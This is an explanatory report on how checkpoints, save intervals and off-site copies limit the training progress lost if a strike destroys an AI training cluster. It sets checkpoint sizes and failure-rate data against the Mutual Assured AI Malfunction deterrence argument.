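# How checkpoints and off-site copies limit the training progress lost when an AI cluster is destroyed

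## What does a strike on a training cluster destroy?

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips, usually in one data center, wired together to build a single AI model. Building a leading model takes such a cluster weeks or months. An attack that destroys the site destroys the chips, but the unfinished model can survive because developers regularly save its full state and can keep copies elsewhere. The developer then loses only the training done since the newest surviving copy, which can be as little as a few hours' work. The chips and buildings may take years to replace.

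### How a training run builds up

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, has it predict each next word or word fragment, and scores the predictions against the real text. It then works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. This is one training step, and the next step repeats it with another batch. Facts end up in the weights through a great many of these small adjustments, none of which contains much by itself, rather than through someone programming them in. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* gives the example that Paris is the capital of France.

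The optimizer is the rule that sets how far each weight moves. The simplest optimizer subtracts from each weight a small multiple of its gradient, a number that gives the direction and steepness of the error for that weight. Developers of large models generally prefer more complex optimizers such as Adam, which use more memory but make faster and more reliable progress, as Manning's *How does GPT Learn?* explains. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. One averages the recent gradients, which smooths out noise between batches. The other averages their squares, and Adam uses it to shorten the steps of weights whose gradients are large or erratic. Many runs also do most of their arithmetic with rounded weights but keep a high-precision copy, because rounding would erase the smallest adjustments. The running averages and the high-precision copy make up the optimizer state.

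Each step starts from the weights and optimizer state that the previous step left behind, so the steps have to run in order. Developers can divide the work within a step among thousands of chips, and they need to do so to train a large model in a reasonable time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days, according to *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. That is about 21 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour), which would take a single chip about 2,400 years.

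An attacker who destroys a training cluster might hope to wipe out months of work, because the largest training runs still take that long even though clusters have become faster. OpenAI's original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site near Atlanta could already do 23 runs of that size in a month. But developers have used the extra computing power for bigger models and more experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs will probably not grow much beyond nine months, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a longer run would do worse than one started later with better tools. On Epoch AI's trend lines, the leading runs reach that limit around 2027.

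A run that long cannot depend on every machine working throughout. One H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, or roughly six years, but Meta's 16,384 H100s had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Each chip does part of a shared calculation, so one failure can stop the whole job. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume training: the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the training data and the random seeds.

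Someone who only wants to use the model needs only its weights. To continue training it, a developer must also save the optimizer state, as *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) advises users of the PyTorch software library. This makes the file considerably larger than the model itself. The developer does not need a record of the earlier training steps, because the checkpoint already reflects their combined effect.

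Developers designed checkpointing to handle chip failures. The fastest place to save a checkpoint is inside the cluster, where a strike would destroy it along with the hardware. Epoch AI leaves fires, earthquakes and hurricanes out of its failure model and notes that protecting against them requires checkpoints in remote storage. Protecting against a missile strike also requires remote checkpoints.

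### Progress, capacity and delay

Suppose a missile destroys a cluster at noon, and the newest complete copy at another site captured the training run as it stood at 9 a.m. The developer must resume from 9 a.m., the recovery point, and repeat three hours of training, which are the lost progress. The loss is the same whether the run was in its first week or its last, because the copy contains the effect of every step up to 9 a.m. A copy from 11 a.m. does not count if only part of it had arrived by noon.

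If no copy existed elsewhere, a strike would destroy all the progress made so far, which would be a few days of training in the first week and nearly the whole run in the last week.

Lost progress can also be measured in GPU-hours, which make the same delay look larger on a bigger cluster. Three hours of the Llama 3.1 run came to about 49,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2 percent of the total. Clusters have since grown much larger. In late May 2026 the largest single site, Meta's Prometheus, had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's count. If one run filled that site, losing three hours of progress would set the developer back by only those three hours, but the loss would come to 2.3 million GPU-hours, more than a tenth of the Llama 3.1 total.

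The lost capacity consists of the chips, the power and cooling equipment, and the buildings, none of which a checkpoint can restore. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, and one gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes. The sites Epoch AI was tracking took 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to their first gigawatt. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These are peacetime figures. After an attack, a developer might rebuild faster by reusing permits and grid connections, or more slowly because chips were scarce or nobody would insure the site. The lost chips would probably have had other work too, such as smaller experiments or answering users' requests, and that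 work would also stop or move.

The delay before training restarts is a separate loss, though it is very short after an ordinary breakdown. *Leto* (2026) tested a recovery system on a 64-chip job, with checkpoints held in the memory of other servers and spare servers ready. Recovery from one breakdown took 88 seconds, of which the replacement server spent 35 starting up and loading the checkpoint and the job spent 53 repeating lost work. Epoch AI roughly estimates that loading the saved state back onto the chips would take five minutes for a run the size of Llama 3.1.

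All of this assumes that the rest of the cluster survives, but a strike on the whole site would destroy the spare servers too. A developer with a second large site could clear other jobs off it, bring in the checkpoint and adapt the software to a different number or type of chips. A developer without one would have to rent or build capacity, which could delay training by months or years.

Lost progress is the main subject here, and the other two losses are the scale on which to judge it. Some invented numbers show how they combine. Take a run that should last 100 days, and destroy the cluster on day 40, with 60 days of training still to do. The developer finds a replacement cluster after 10 days, but it works at half the speed. Ignoring smaller complications, the run finishes late by

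delay + remaining training × (slowdown − 1) + lost progress × slowdown

where the slowdown is 2, because everything now takes twice as long. The delay contributes 10 days. The slower cluster adds 60 days to the training that remained. If the surviving copy was three hours old, repeating the lost work takes six hours, and the run finishes about 70 days late, almost entirely because of the missing hardware. With a copy one week old the run would be 84 days late. With no surviving copy it would be 150 days late, and lost progress would account for more than half of that.

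Whether the developer loses mainly hardware or mainly training progress in a strike therefore depends on the age of the newest copy outside the strike's reach. It also depends on what other clusters the developer owns. If an equally fast cluster were free the next morning, the same strike with a three-hour-old copy would delay the run by about a day.

### Why a state might strike

The case for such attacks comes from a theory of deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that states will act to stop a rival from using AI to gain permanent dominance. Under its proposed regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction,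 the standoff in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

Rival states fear superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the developing state could lose control of the system, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies. They think the most likely route to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next. In their view, a rival that began pursuing one would clearly warrant disruption.

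Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a rival disables an AI project before it succeeds, whether or not anyone has been attacked, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. The MAIM threat therefore depends on how far sabotage would set the project back, and critics have questioned whether the setback would be large enough to deter a determined state.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible interventions on an escalation ladder, so that a state can show growing alarm without going straight to force. The first step is espionage, to find out what the rival is building and how far along it is. The second is covert sabotage, in which an insider might tamper with the weights or training data, or hackers might degrade the run so that the finished model performs poorly. Overt cyberattacks follow, for example on a data center's cooling or the power plants that supply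 it. These stop the work but may leave most of the chips intact. Next come physical attacks on data centers, and then wider threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The three do not recommend bombing as a routine measure, and they write that "kinetic attacks", meaning attacks with physical force, "are likely unnecessary". That judgment depends on milder measures, such as hacking, continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that developers may harden their projects against hacking and other sabotage, which would leave only the threat of missiles as a deterrent, a situation it considers dangerously unstable. Physical attack is also the hardest threat to protect the largest sites from. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these sites are too big, and give off too much heat, to be put underground easily. Hall (2026) reported in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* that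 data centers were attacked in the wars of 2026, in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

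## How large is the saved state of a frontier model?

A developer can keep a recent copy out of reach of such attacks only if the checkpoint is small enough to send away often. A checkpoint of a model with one trillion weights is about 14 terabytes (TB). The largest model that Elon Musk's company xAI has said it is training would need ten times as much, about 140 TB, which would fit on three 60 TB solid-state drives. *Take a Break* (Mazzie, 2026) includes drives of that size in test results for the memory maker Micron.

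### Fourteen bytes for each parameter

Engineers estimate the size of a checkpoint by multiplying the number of weights, which they usually call parameters, by the bytes they save for each one. In the most common setup, the chips calculate with weights rounded to 2 bytes, enough for two or three significant digits. The optimizer's high-precision copy takes 4 bytes per weight, and so does each of Adam's two running averages. The total is

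working weight (2) + high-precision copy (4) + two running averages (4 + 4) = 14 bytes

A checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, 12 of which are optimizer state. The checkpoint for Llama 3.1 405B is therefore 5.7 TB. A model with one trillion parameters would need 14 TB, and one with ten trillion would need 140 TB.

*DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) examined the checkpoints of three versions of Meta's Llama 2, which are smaller than frontier models. The version with 7 billion parameters had 13 gigabytes (GB) of weights and 82 GB of optimizer state, close to the six-to-one ratio that the formula gives. The random seeds, settings and other bookkeeping took up 40 megabytes, less than 0.05 percent of the total.

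Other sources use slightly different multipliers, mostly because they count different things. The storage engineer Glenn Lockwood suggests 16 bytes per parameter, based on the memory needed for training, which includes gradients, typically at 2 bytes each. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) puts the training memory for a model with about 8 billion parameters at 131 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint can leave out the gradients, because the next batch of text produces new ones. A developer can also leave out the working weights and store only 12 bytes per parameter, since rounding the high-precision copy recreates them. For Llama 3.1 405B, using 16 bytes instead of 12 raises the estimate only from 4.9 to 6.5 TB.

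Changes to the optimizer make a larger difference. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes Nvidia's training software, which stores Adam's two averages at 2 bytes each and converts them to 4 bytes only for the calculation. The authors report no loss of speed. In their example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, this reduces the optimizer state from 12 to 8 bytes per parameter, and so the full checkpoint from 14 to 10.

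Muon, a newer optimizer, also needs 10 bytes per parameter. It keeps a running average of the gradients but not of their squares. Instead, it treats each block of weights as a matrix and adjusts the update so that no direction in the matrix changes much more than the others. A developer who also stored the running average at 2 bytes would need only 8 bytes per parameter.

Several recent large models use Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) applies it to most of the model and keeps a variant of Adam for a few parts, such as the table that turns words into numbers. The optimizer still stores each weight in 4 bytes, even though the chips calculate with much less precise versions. The model's successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), added large lookup tables, which Adam would have needed a lot of extra memory to train. The developers switched those tables to an update that keeps a single average, and found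 that it also trained the model better than Adam did.

A more drastic way to save space is to stop training most of the weights. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters. Adam's averages alone would have taken about 800 GB for more than 100 billion of those parameters. The developers compressed and then froze those weights, and trained small add-on matrices with 2.26 billion parameters, whose averages took about 18 GB. Freezing weights also changes what the model can learn, so it is not equivalent to ordinary training.

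### Published sizes and estimates

The number of parameters is the more uncertain half of the calculation because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish it for their leading models. The best figures come from Chinese developers that release their weights, so anyone can count the parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports one trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. In July 2026 Kimi, Moonshot AI's model team, announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion and called it the first open model of that size. By the team's account, K3 still trailed the best closed models, which may well be larger.

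Musk has given parameter counts for xAI's models but hasn't released anything that would let outsiders check them. He put Grok 4.8 at 2.5 trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a Chinese news report. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training models with six and ten trillion parameters. Either could become Grok 5, which was still unreleased in early December, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk has also put Anthropic's Claude Opus at about five trillion parameters, according to the blogger alby13 (2026). A model of that size would have a checkpoint of 50 to 70 TB, but the parameter count is a competitor's unconfirmed estimate.

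The sizes below are calculations from these parameter counts, not measurements.

| Model | Parameters | Basis for the count | Weights only, 2 bytes | Full, one average, 10 bytes | Full, Adam, 14 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | Published | 0.8 TB | 4.1 TB | 5.7 TB |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | Published | 2 TB | 10 TB | 14 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | Published | 3.2 TB | 16 TB | 22 TB |
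| Grok 4.8 (2026) | 2.5 trillion | Musk's statement | 5 TB | 25 TB | 35 TB |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | Published | 5.6 TB | 28 TB | 39 TB |
| xAI model in training | 6 trillion | Musk's statement | 12 TB | 60 TB | 84 TB |
| xAI model in training | 10 trillion | Musk's statement | 20 TB | 100 TB | 140 TB |

The Kimi and DeepSeek models use versions of Muon, so the 10-byte column is probably closer for them, if their developers store Muon's single average at 4 bytes. For the closed models, the 14-byte column is a reasonable upper estimate. A leading developer's checkpoint in late 2026 is therefore probably between 20 and 140 TB, and most of that range comes from not knowing how big the models are.

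### Why the number of chips does not matter

As Lockwood points out, the space needed for a checkpoint grows with the model, not with the cluster. To use more chips, developers usually run more replicas of the model, each on different text, and combine the results at every step. The replicas then hold identical weights, so the developer needs to save only one.

Extra chips do let the developer divide up the saving, because each can write a different piece. Llama 3.1's 5.7 TB would come to about 350 megabytes for each of its 16,384 chips, and half that with twice as many chips. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* that a checkpoint divided this way usually consists of hundreds to thousands of files, each from a few megabytes to several gigabytes. The pieces do not overlap, so a copy that lacks one of the large files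 lacks part of the model.

Larger clusters tend to have larger checkpoints, as Mazzie's slides show, presumably because developers build bigger clusters to train bigger models. Maurya and colleagues explain that adding layers to a model increases its checkpoint roughly in proportion, whereas doubling the width of every layer makes the checkpoint about four times as large.

A model can have far more parameters than it uses at any one moment. Most of the largest published models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or word fragment). In Kimi K3, such a layer has 896 experts, and the router picks 16. According to its model card, Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on a token, less than 4 percent.

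This means the model takes much less computation to run, but its checkpoint is no smaller. The next token may go to other experts, and a training batch contains millions of tokens, so the router will normally send tokens to nearly all the experts in one step. Each expert has its own weights and optimizer state. If the developer saved only the 104 billion parameters that K3 used on one token, the file would be about 1 TB instead of 28 TB, but most of the model would be missing.

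### Copies of the weights alone

A weights-only copy at 2 bytes per parameter is one-seventh the size of a full Adam checkpoint, and the copies that developers release are often even smaller. Kimi K3's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face fill 96 files of about 17 GB each, or 1.6 TB, roughly a seventeenth of the 28 TB estimated for its full checkpoint. The files are this small because its developer trained the model, in the later stages, to work with weights rounded to 4 bits, or half a byte.

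A copy of only the rounded weights is a poor starting point for more training. During training, DeepSeek's software also rounds many of the weights to 4 bits, but it does so afresh at each step from the 4-byte copy, to which it applies every adjustment. Someone who had only the rounded weights would have lost the running averages and any small adjustments that had not yet added up to enough to change the rounded values. A developer with nothing else could still try to continue from those weights, though this would set the run back somewhat.

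### What reinforcement learning adds

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and software or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. A failure in this phase interrupts both the training and any unfinished attempts, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

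DeepSeek saves these attempts by adding each new token to a log as soon as the model produces it. When the cluster pauses a job to make room for a more urgent one, the system also saves the model's intermediate calculations for the text so far. If a chip fails before they are saved, the system recomputes them from the log. In many tasks, the model issues commands on a simulated computer, and DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of these computers at once. The system records every command and its result, so after an interruption it can reuse the results instead of running the commands again.

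DeepSeek's engineers reject the simpler approach of keeping the finished attempts and restarting the others. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so this approach would bias the training data toward them, and the model would learn to write short answers. A developer could avoid the bias by discarding the whole batch, but would lose the time spent producing it.

These records are usually much smaller than the checkpoint. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a training system for a Qwen model, 32 attempts took about 1 GB, while the trainer's own state took about 1.4 TB. Most of that 1 GB was probably a record of which experts had handled each token, because the text needs only a few bytes per token. At the same rate, 100,000 attempts would take about 3 TB with the expert records and far less without them.

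Other models used in training can take more space than the checkpoint of the model being trained. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. Ten specialists the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 32 TB at 2 bytes per parameter, twice the estimated 16 TB for the single model's checkpoint. But the specialists no longer change at that stage, so the developer has to copy them off-site only once.

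### Compressed and partial checkpoints

Developers can also shrink the checkpoint by storing numbers less precisely or saving only part of the model each time. In its review of earlier methods, *BitSnap* (2025) reports that one of them makes checkpoints nearly 75 percent smaller by storing numbers in 8 bits. Replacing a 4-byte number with a 1-byte one saves 75 percent, so a whole checkpoint can shrink that much only if the method compresses the weights too. Compressing Adam's averages alone would reduce 14 bytes per parameter to 8, a saving of 43 percent. Another method deletes optimizer values classified as unimportant. *BitSnap* warns that runs resumed from the resulting checkpoints can show abnormal errors, which take extra computing to repair.

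Partial saving works well for mixture-of-experts models because the experts make up most of the file. *MoC-System* (2024) saves only some of the experts at each checkpoint. If a developer saved an eighth of the experts each time, in rotation, each save would be not much more than an eighth of the full size. After a failure, though, the most outdated experts would be seven saves behind the rest of the model, and their training since then would be lost.

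*LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds up the changes in each layer and saves the layer, with its optimizer state, once the sum passes a threshold. It also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without being saved. After a failure, the software assembles a model from the newest copy of each layer and resumes training. In the paper's tests, this reduced the total volume of checkpoint data by a factor of up to 22.6, and the error after restarting stayed within 0.54 percent of an uninterrupted run.

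Sun and colleagues tested only the later stages of training, on models including one with 7 billion parameters. Weights change faster early in a run, so layers would pass the threshold more often and the savings would probably be smaller. The method reduces the data a developer has to send more than the data it has to store, because a distant site would still need a copy of every layer, and one complete set would take up as much space as an ordinary checkpoint. The layers in that set would also date from different training steps, so it would have no single recovery point.

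## How often do training runs save, and what sets the interval?

Published intervals between checkpoints range from a single training step, which takes seconds, to more than three hours. Most saves make the chips wait, so saving too often wastes computing time, but saving too rarely means repeating more training after each failure. Engineers balance these losses with the Young/Daly rule. John Young published the basic formula in 1974, and John Daly later refined it.

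### The Young/Daly rule

The rule gives the best save interval, T, which is the amount of training to do between saves. It uses two measurements from the training run. The stall, d, is how long training stops at each save, and the mean time between interruptions, M, is the average running time before a failure stops the job.

Saving costs d for every T of training, a fraction of d/T. A failure can come at any moment between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, or T/2. Failures come once every M, so repeating the lost work costs a further fraction of T/(2M). Together,

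wasted fraction = d/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to T, −d/T² + 1/(2M), is zero. That happens when T² = 2dM, so the best interval is

T = √(2dM)

At this interval the two costs are equal, and the wasted fraction is √(2d/M).

Suppose failures come every 150 minutes on average. If each save stalls training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is about 12 minutes, and the run loses about 4 percent of its time to saving and another 4 percent to repeated work. With a 5-second stall, the best interval is 5 minutes and the total loss is 3.3 percent. The best interval grows with the square root of the stall time, so cutting the stall to one-sixth shortens the interval only by a factor of about 2.4.

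Saving somewhat more or less often than the optimum adds little waste. With the 30-second stall, saving every 6 or 24 minutes would waste about 10 percent, compared with 8 percent at the optimum. Saving once an hour would waste about 21 percent.

*GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same optimum for language models, counting the interval in training steps. The paper argues that the stall matters more than the interval. Once a developer has found the best interval, only shorter stalls, faster restarts or fewer failures can reduce the waste further.

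Asynchronous checkpointing is the usual way to shorten the stall. The chips pause only while they copy their state to nearby memory, and the servers move it to slower storage while training continues. GoCkpt spreads the first copy over several training steps. Because the pieces come from different steps, the system also copies the gradients and uses them to update the older pieces. In tests, this shortened the stall by up to 86.7 percent compared with the best earlier method. By the Young/Daly rule, a reduction that large would make the best interval almost two-thirds shorter.

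### Failures in larger clusters

A cluster with more chips fails more often. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 fails once per 50,000 hours on average, so M, the cluster's mean time between failures, is 50,000 hours divided by the number of chips. The table applies the Young/Daly rule to these values of M.

| Chips | Mean time between interruptions | Best interval (and waste), 30-second stall | Best interval (and waste), 5-second stall |
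|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 14 minutes (7%) | 5.5 minutes (3%) |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes (18%) | 2.2 minutes (7%) |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | 1.7 minutes (58%) | 42 seconds (24%) |

The best interval between saves shrinks with the square root of the number of chips, so a cluster four times as large should save twice as often. The share of time wasted grows with the same square root, so a pause for saving that hardly matters on 16,384 chips would be a serious problem on a million.

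Epoch AI derived this figure from the Llama 3.1 run alone, dividing its total chip-hours by the 419 unexpected interruptions. Most of these were hardware faults, but some had other causes, so an individual H100 probably runs for longer than this before it fails.

Meta also stopped the run 47 times on purpose, for maintenance such as software updates. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the time between hardware failures in this run as 2.78 hours, which matches the average interval between all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. The unexpected ones alone came every 3.1 hours. The distinction matters for lost progress because operators can save just before a planned stop and lose almost nothing.

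Planned stops are common. In three months of ByteDance's records, covering 778,135 training jobs, 17 percent of incidents were manual restarts to change the code or data. To avoid some of these restarts, ByteDance delays non-urgent changes until a failure stops the job anyway or a time limit, such as 24 hours, runs out.

Other runs have had very different failure rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a Meta job with about 32,000 chips, or one every 2.6 hours at eight chips per server. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, analyzes a 504-chip cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, in late 2025. The job used 480 chips at a time, with the rest as spares, and ran for an average of 56 hours between interruptions. By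 contrast, Meta's earlier OPT-175B run restarted more than 105 times in 33 days, according to Zhang and colleagues.

| Run | Chips | Mean time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 992 A100 | 7.5 hours | 7,500 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Solar Open (2025) | 480 B200 | 56 hours | 27,000 |
| Meta job (reported in 2026) | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
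| Meta estimate for a larger cluster (2026) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The counts are not strictly comparable, since Lablup's, for example, includes some sessions that operators ended themselves. Even so, a developer cannot safely multiply one company's failure rate by the number of chips. If Meta's 100,000-chip cluster failed at the same rate per chip as its 32,000-chip job, it would have a failure about every 50 minutes instead of every 18.

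The failure rate also changes with the hardware. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, memory on the chips caused 23 percent of interruptions. Faults in devices connected to each server's internal data link caused another 18 percent, though these faults had been negligible in an earlier version of the job.

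Because of the square root, these uncertainties have less effect on the save interval. The best and worst rates in the table differ by a factor of 11, but the optimal interval changes by a factor of only about 3.3.

### When the rule breaks down

The Young/Daly rule treats failures as random events that are equally likely at any moment, but real interruptions are less uniform. On the Solar Open cluster, operators ended some sessions shortly after a save and lost only three to six minutes of training, while some unexpected failures erased two to three hours. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit such losses at Meta, where urgent jobs sometimes take chips from less urgent ones. Scheduling software that tracks when each job last saved can interrupt one that has just done so.

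The save interval must also be much shorter than the time between failures. Otherwise a second failure may strike while the job is still repeating the work lost in the first. Epoch AI derives an exact version that allows for this. The average time needed to complete one interval and its save is

M(e^(T/M) − 1) + d

When T is small compared with M, this is almost the same as T + T²/(2M) + d, which gives the simple rule. For failures every 150 minutes and a 30-second stall, the exact formula gives a best interval of 11.9 minutes instead of the simple rule's 12.2. For a million chips with the same stall, it gives 1.5 minutes instead of 1.7, and the run takes 63 percent longer than it would without failures instead of 58 percent longer.

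Neither formula includes the time needed to restart. If each restart takes R, restarts waste a further fraction R/M of the time, however often the developer saves, so they do not change the best interval. They can still be the largest source of lost time. ByteDance found that some jobs hang without any error message, and the software may not detect this until a timeout 30 or 60 minutes later. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, 10-minute restarts would leave only 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 percent, before counting any repeated work.

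Meta avoids restarting the whole job after a chip fails by dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of chips, each holding a full replica of the model. Only the failed chip's group stops, while the others continue training. Once repaired, the group copies the current state directly from a healthy one. In a test with 98,000 chips, this reduced the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

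The system still writes a checkpoint to storage outside the training servers, but only for restarting the entire job. It does so every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so the save interval is about 33 minutes. The interval can be longer than the 18 minutes between failures because only a failure that stops all the groups at once sends the job back to the last stored checkpoint. For these checkpoints, M is therefore the time between such failures.

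The rule also depends on the newest checkpoint being good. A faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without stopping, and any checkpoint saved afterward may contain the error. If it does, the developer has to go back to an older one. Such numerical errors caused 37 interruptions on Meta's 32,000-chip job, about 5 percent of the total. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

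### What developers report

Ling-1T, a model with one trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Inclusion AI, had a save interval of 48 minutes. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report by the company's Ling Team, explains how the team calculated it. The team counted the minutes lost per day. If each save costs C minutes, the job fails F times a day and the interval is s minutes, then with 1,440 minutes in a day,

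minutes lost per day = 1440C/s + Fs/2 + restart time

The total is lowest when s = √(2880C/F). This is the Young/Daly rule in other units, since the mean time between interruptions is 1440/F. The report's appendix gives the minimum daily loss from saving and repeated work as about 54CF minutes, but the correct result is about 54√(CF). This error does not affect the formula for the interval.

The report does not give the values of C and F behind the 48 minutes. The team reports cutting save time from 269 seconds to 30, mainly by reusing the index of what each file contains instead of rebuilding it every time. If C was 30 seconds, a 48-minute interval would be right for a job that failed about every 38 hours. That is plausible for the 2,016 chips on which the team measured its baseline performance, since Epoch AI's failure rate implies one failure about every 25 hours at that size.

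Saving took 2.43 percent of Ling-1T's training time before the improvement and 0.82 percent after it. At 269 and 30 seconds per save, that works out to one save about every three hours at first and about every hour later. The team seems to have used the faster saves to save more often. The rule also predicts that the interval should shrink to a third when the stall becomes nine times shorter.

For most of their training run, the Solar Open developers saved about a third as often as the rule recommends. Lablup's engineers identified 523 saves over 55 days by looking for bursts of traffic to the storage system. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes, as expected for 102 billion parameters at 12 to 14 bytes per parameter. The usual interval was 2.2 hours. With a stall of 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between interruptions, the rule gives an interval of 45 minutes. The stall is approximate,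 because the engineers estimated it from traffic measurements taken every 30 seconds.

On a cluster this small, the longer interval wasted little time, 2.2 percent by the rule compared with 1.3 percent at the optimum. When the developers began training on longer texts, each step took more time and the interval grew to 3.3 hours, which suggests they had set the interval as a number of steps. In the last phase they reduced it to 82 minutes, fairly close to the optimum of 58 minutes.

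Across 23 interruptions, the Solar Open run lost an average of 0.98 hours of training each time, slightly less than half of the usual 2.2-hour interval between checkpoints. Restarting the job took longer, with a median downtime of 1.9 hours when software did it automatically and 3.3 hours when people did it. Loading the checkpoint and training data alone usually took about half an hour.

Developers also save at different rates in different phases of training. The developers of the Beam model set the interval for each phase by weighing the overhead of saving against the training lost in a failure. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps while the model learned to predict text. That would be about every 83 minutes if a step took 20 seconds, as on Meta's 100,000-chip cluster. During reinforcement learning, they saved a 14.5-terabyte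 checkpoint every 2 steps. These steps probably took far longer, because the model had to finish many attempts at its tasks before each update.

The shortest interval on record is one step. Wan and colleagues describe a system at ByteDance in which each server saves its part of the model at every step and sends a backup to another server during gaps in the network traffic. This slows training by less than 0.9 percent. In one three-month job on 9,600 chips, ByteDance's wider system for handling failures kept training running up to 97 percent of the time. By contrast, Wan and colleagues cite typical intervals of 30 minutes or 100 steps for saving to remote storage.

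Intervals of this length are also normal for the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Ding and colleagues used intervals of 30 or 60 minutes in their tests of such models at Meta. These jobs are shorter than language-model runs and restart more often, but the trade-off is the same. For stalls of 15, 30 and 45 seconds, Ding and colleagues found that the wasted time first fell as the interval grew, then rose.

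A run can therefore have several save intervals at once. ByteDance's servers may exchange copies every few seconds, while saves to separate storage elsewhere typically come every half hour or more. The phrase "checkpoints every step" is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear which copies are made that often.

### What the leading laboratories do not publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the save intervals, stalls or failure rates for their current leading models. Epoch AI notes that Google has described keeping copies of the training state in the memory of other chips when it trained an earlier Gemini model, but that description does not include how often it saved checkpoints to storage. Lablup also says that little operating data from large training clusters is public. The detailed records come mostly from Meta and Asian developers, and several describe clusters much smaller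 than today's largest.

The rule allows a rough estimate for the others. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips, fails every 18 to 50 minutes, restarts completely after every failure and stalls for 5 to 30 seconds at each save. The best interval between saves would be about 2 to 7 minutes. A laboratory that recovers from most failures in another way, as Meta does, could reasonably write to storage much less often.

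Epoch AI made a similar calculation for Llama 3.1. If Meta's storage system could write a checkpoint at its full speed of 2 terabytes per second, each save would take about 2.4 seconds, and the rule would recommend saving about every 4 minutes. The calculation doesn't show how often Meta actually saved.

All these calculations concern ordinary failures. A cluster like the one that trained Llama 3.1 would have nearly 2,900 of them in a year, so adding one missile strike would leave M, and so the best interval, almost unchanged. The formula also has no term for where copies are stored, so a developer could follow it while keeping every copy on site.

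## Do bandwidth and storage costs make developers save less often?

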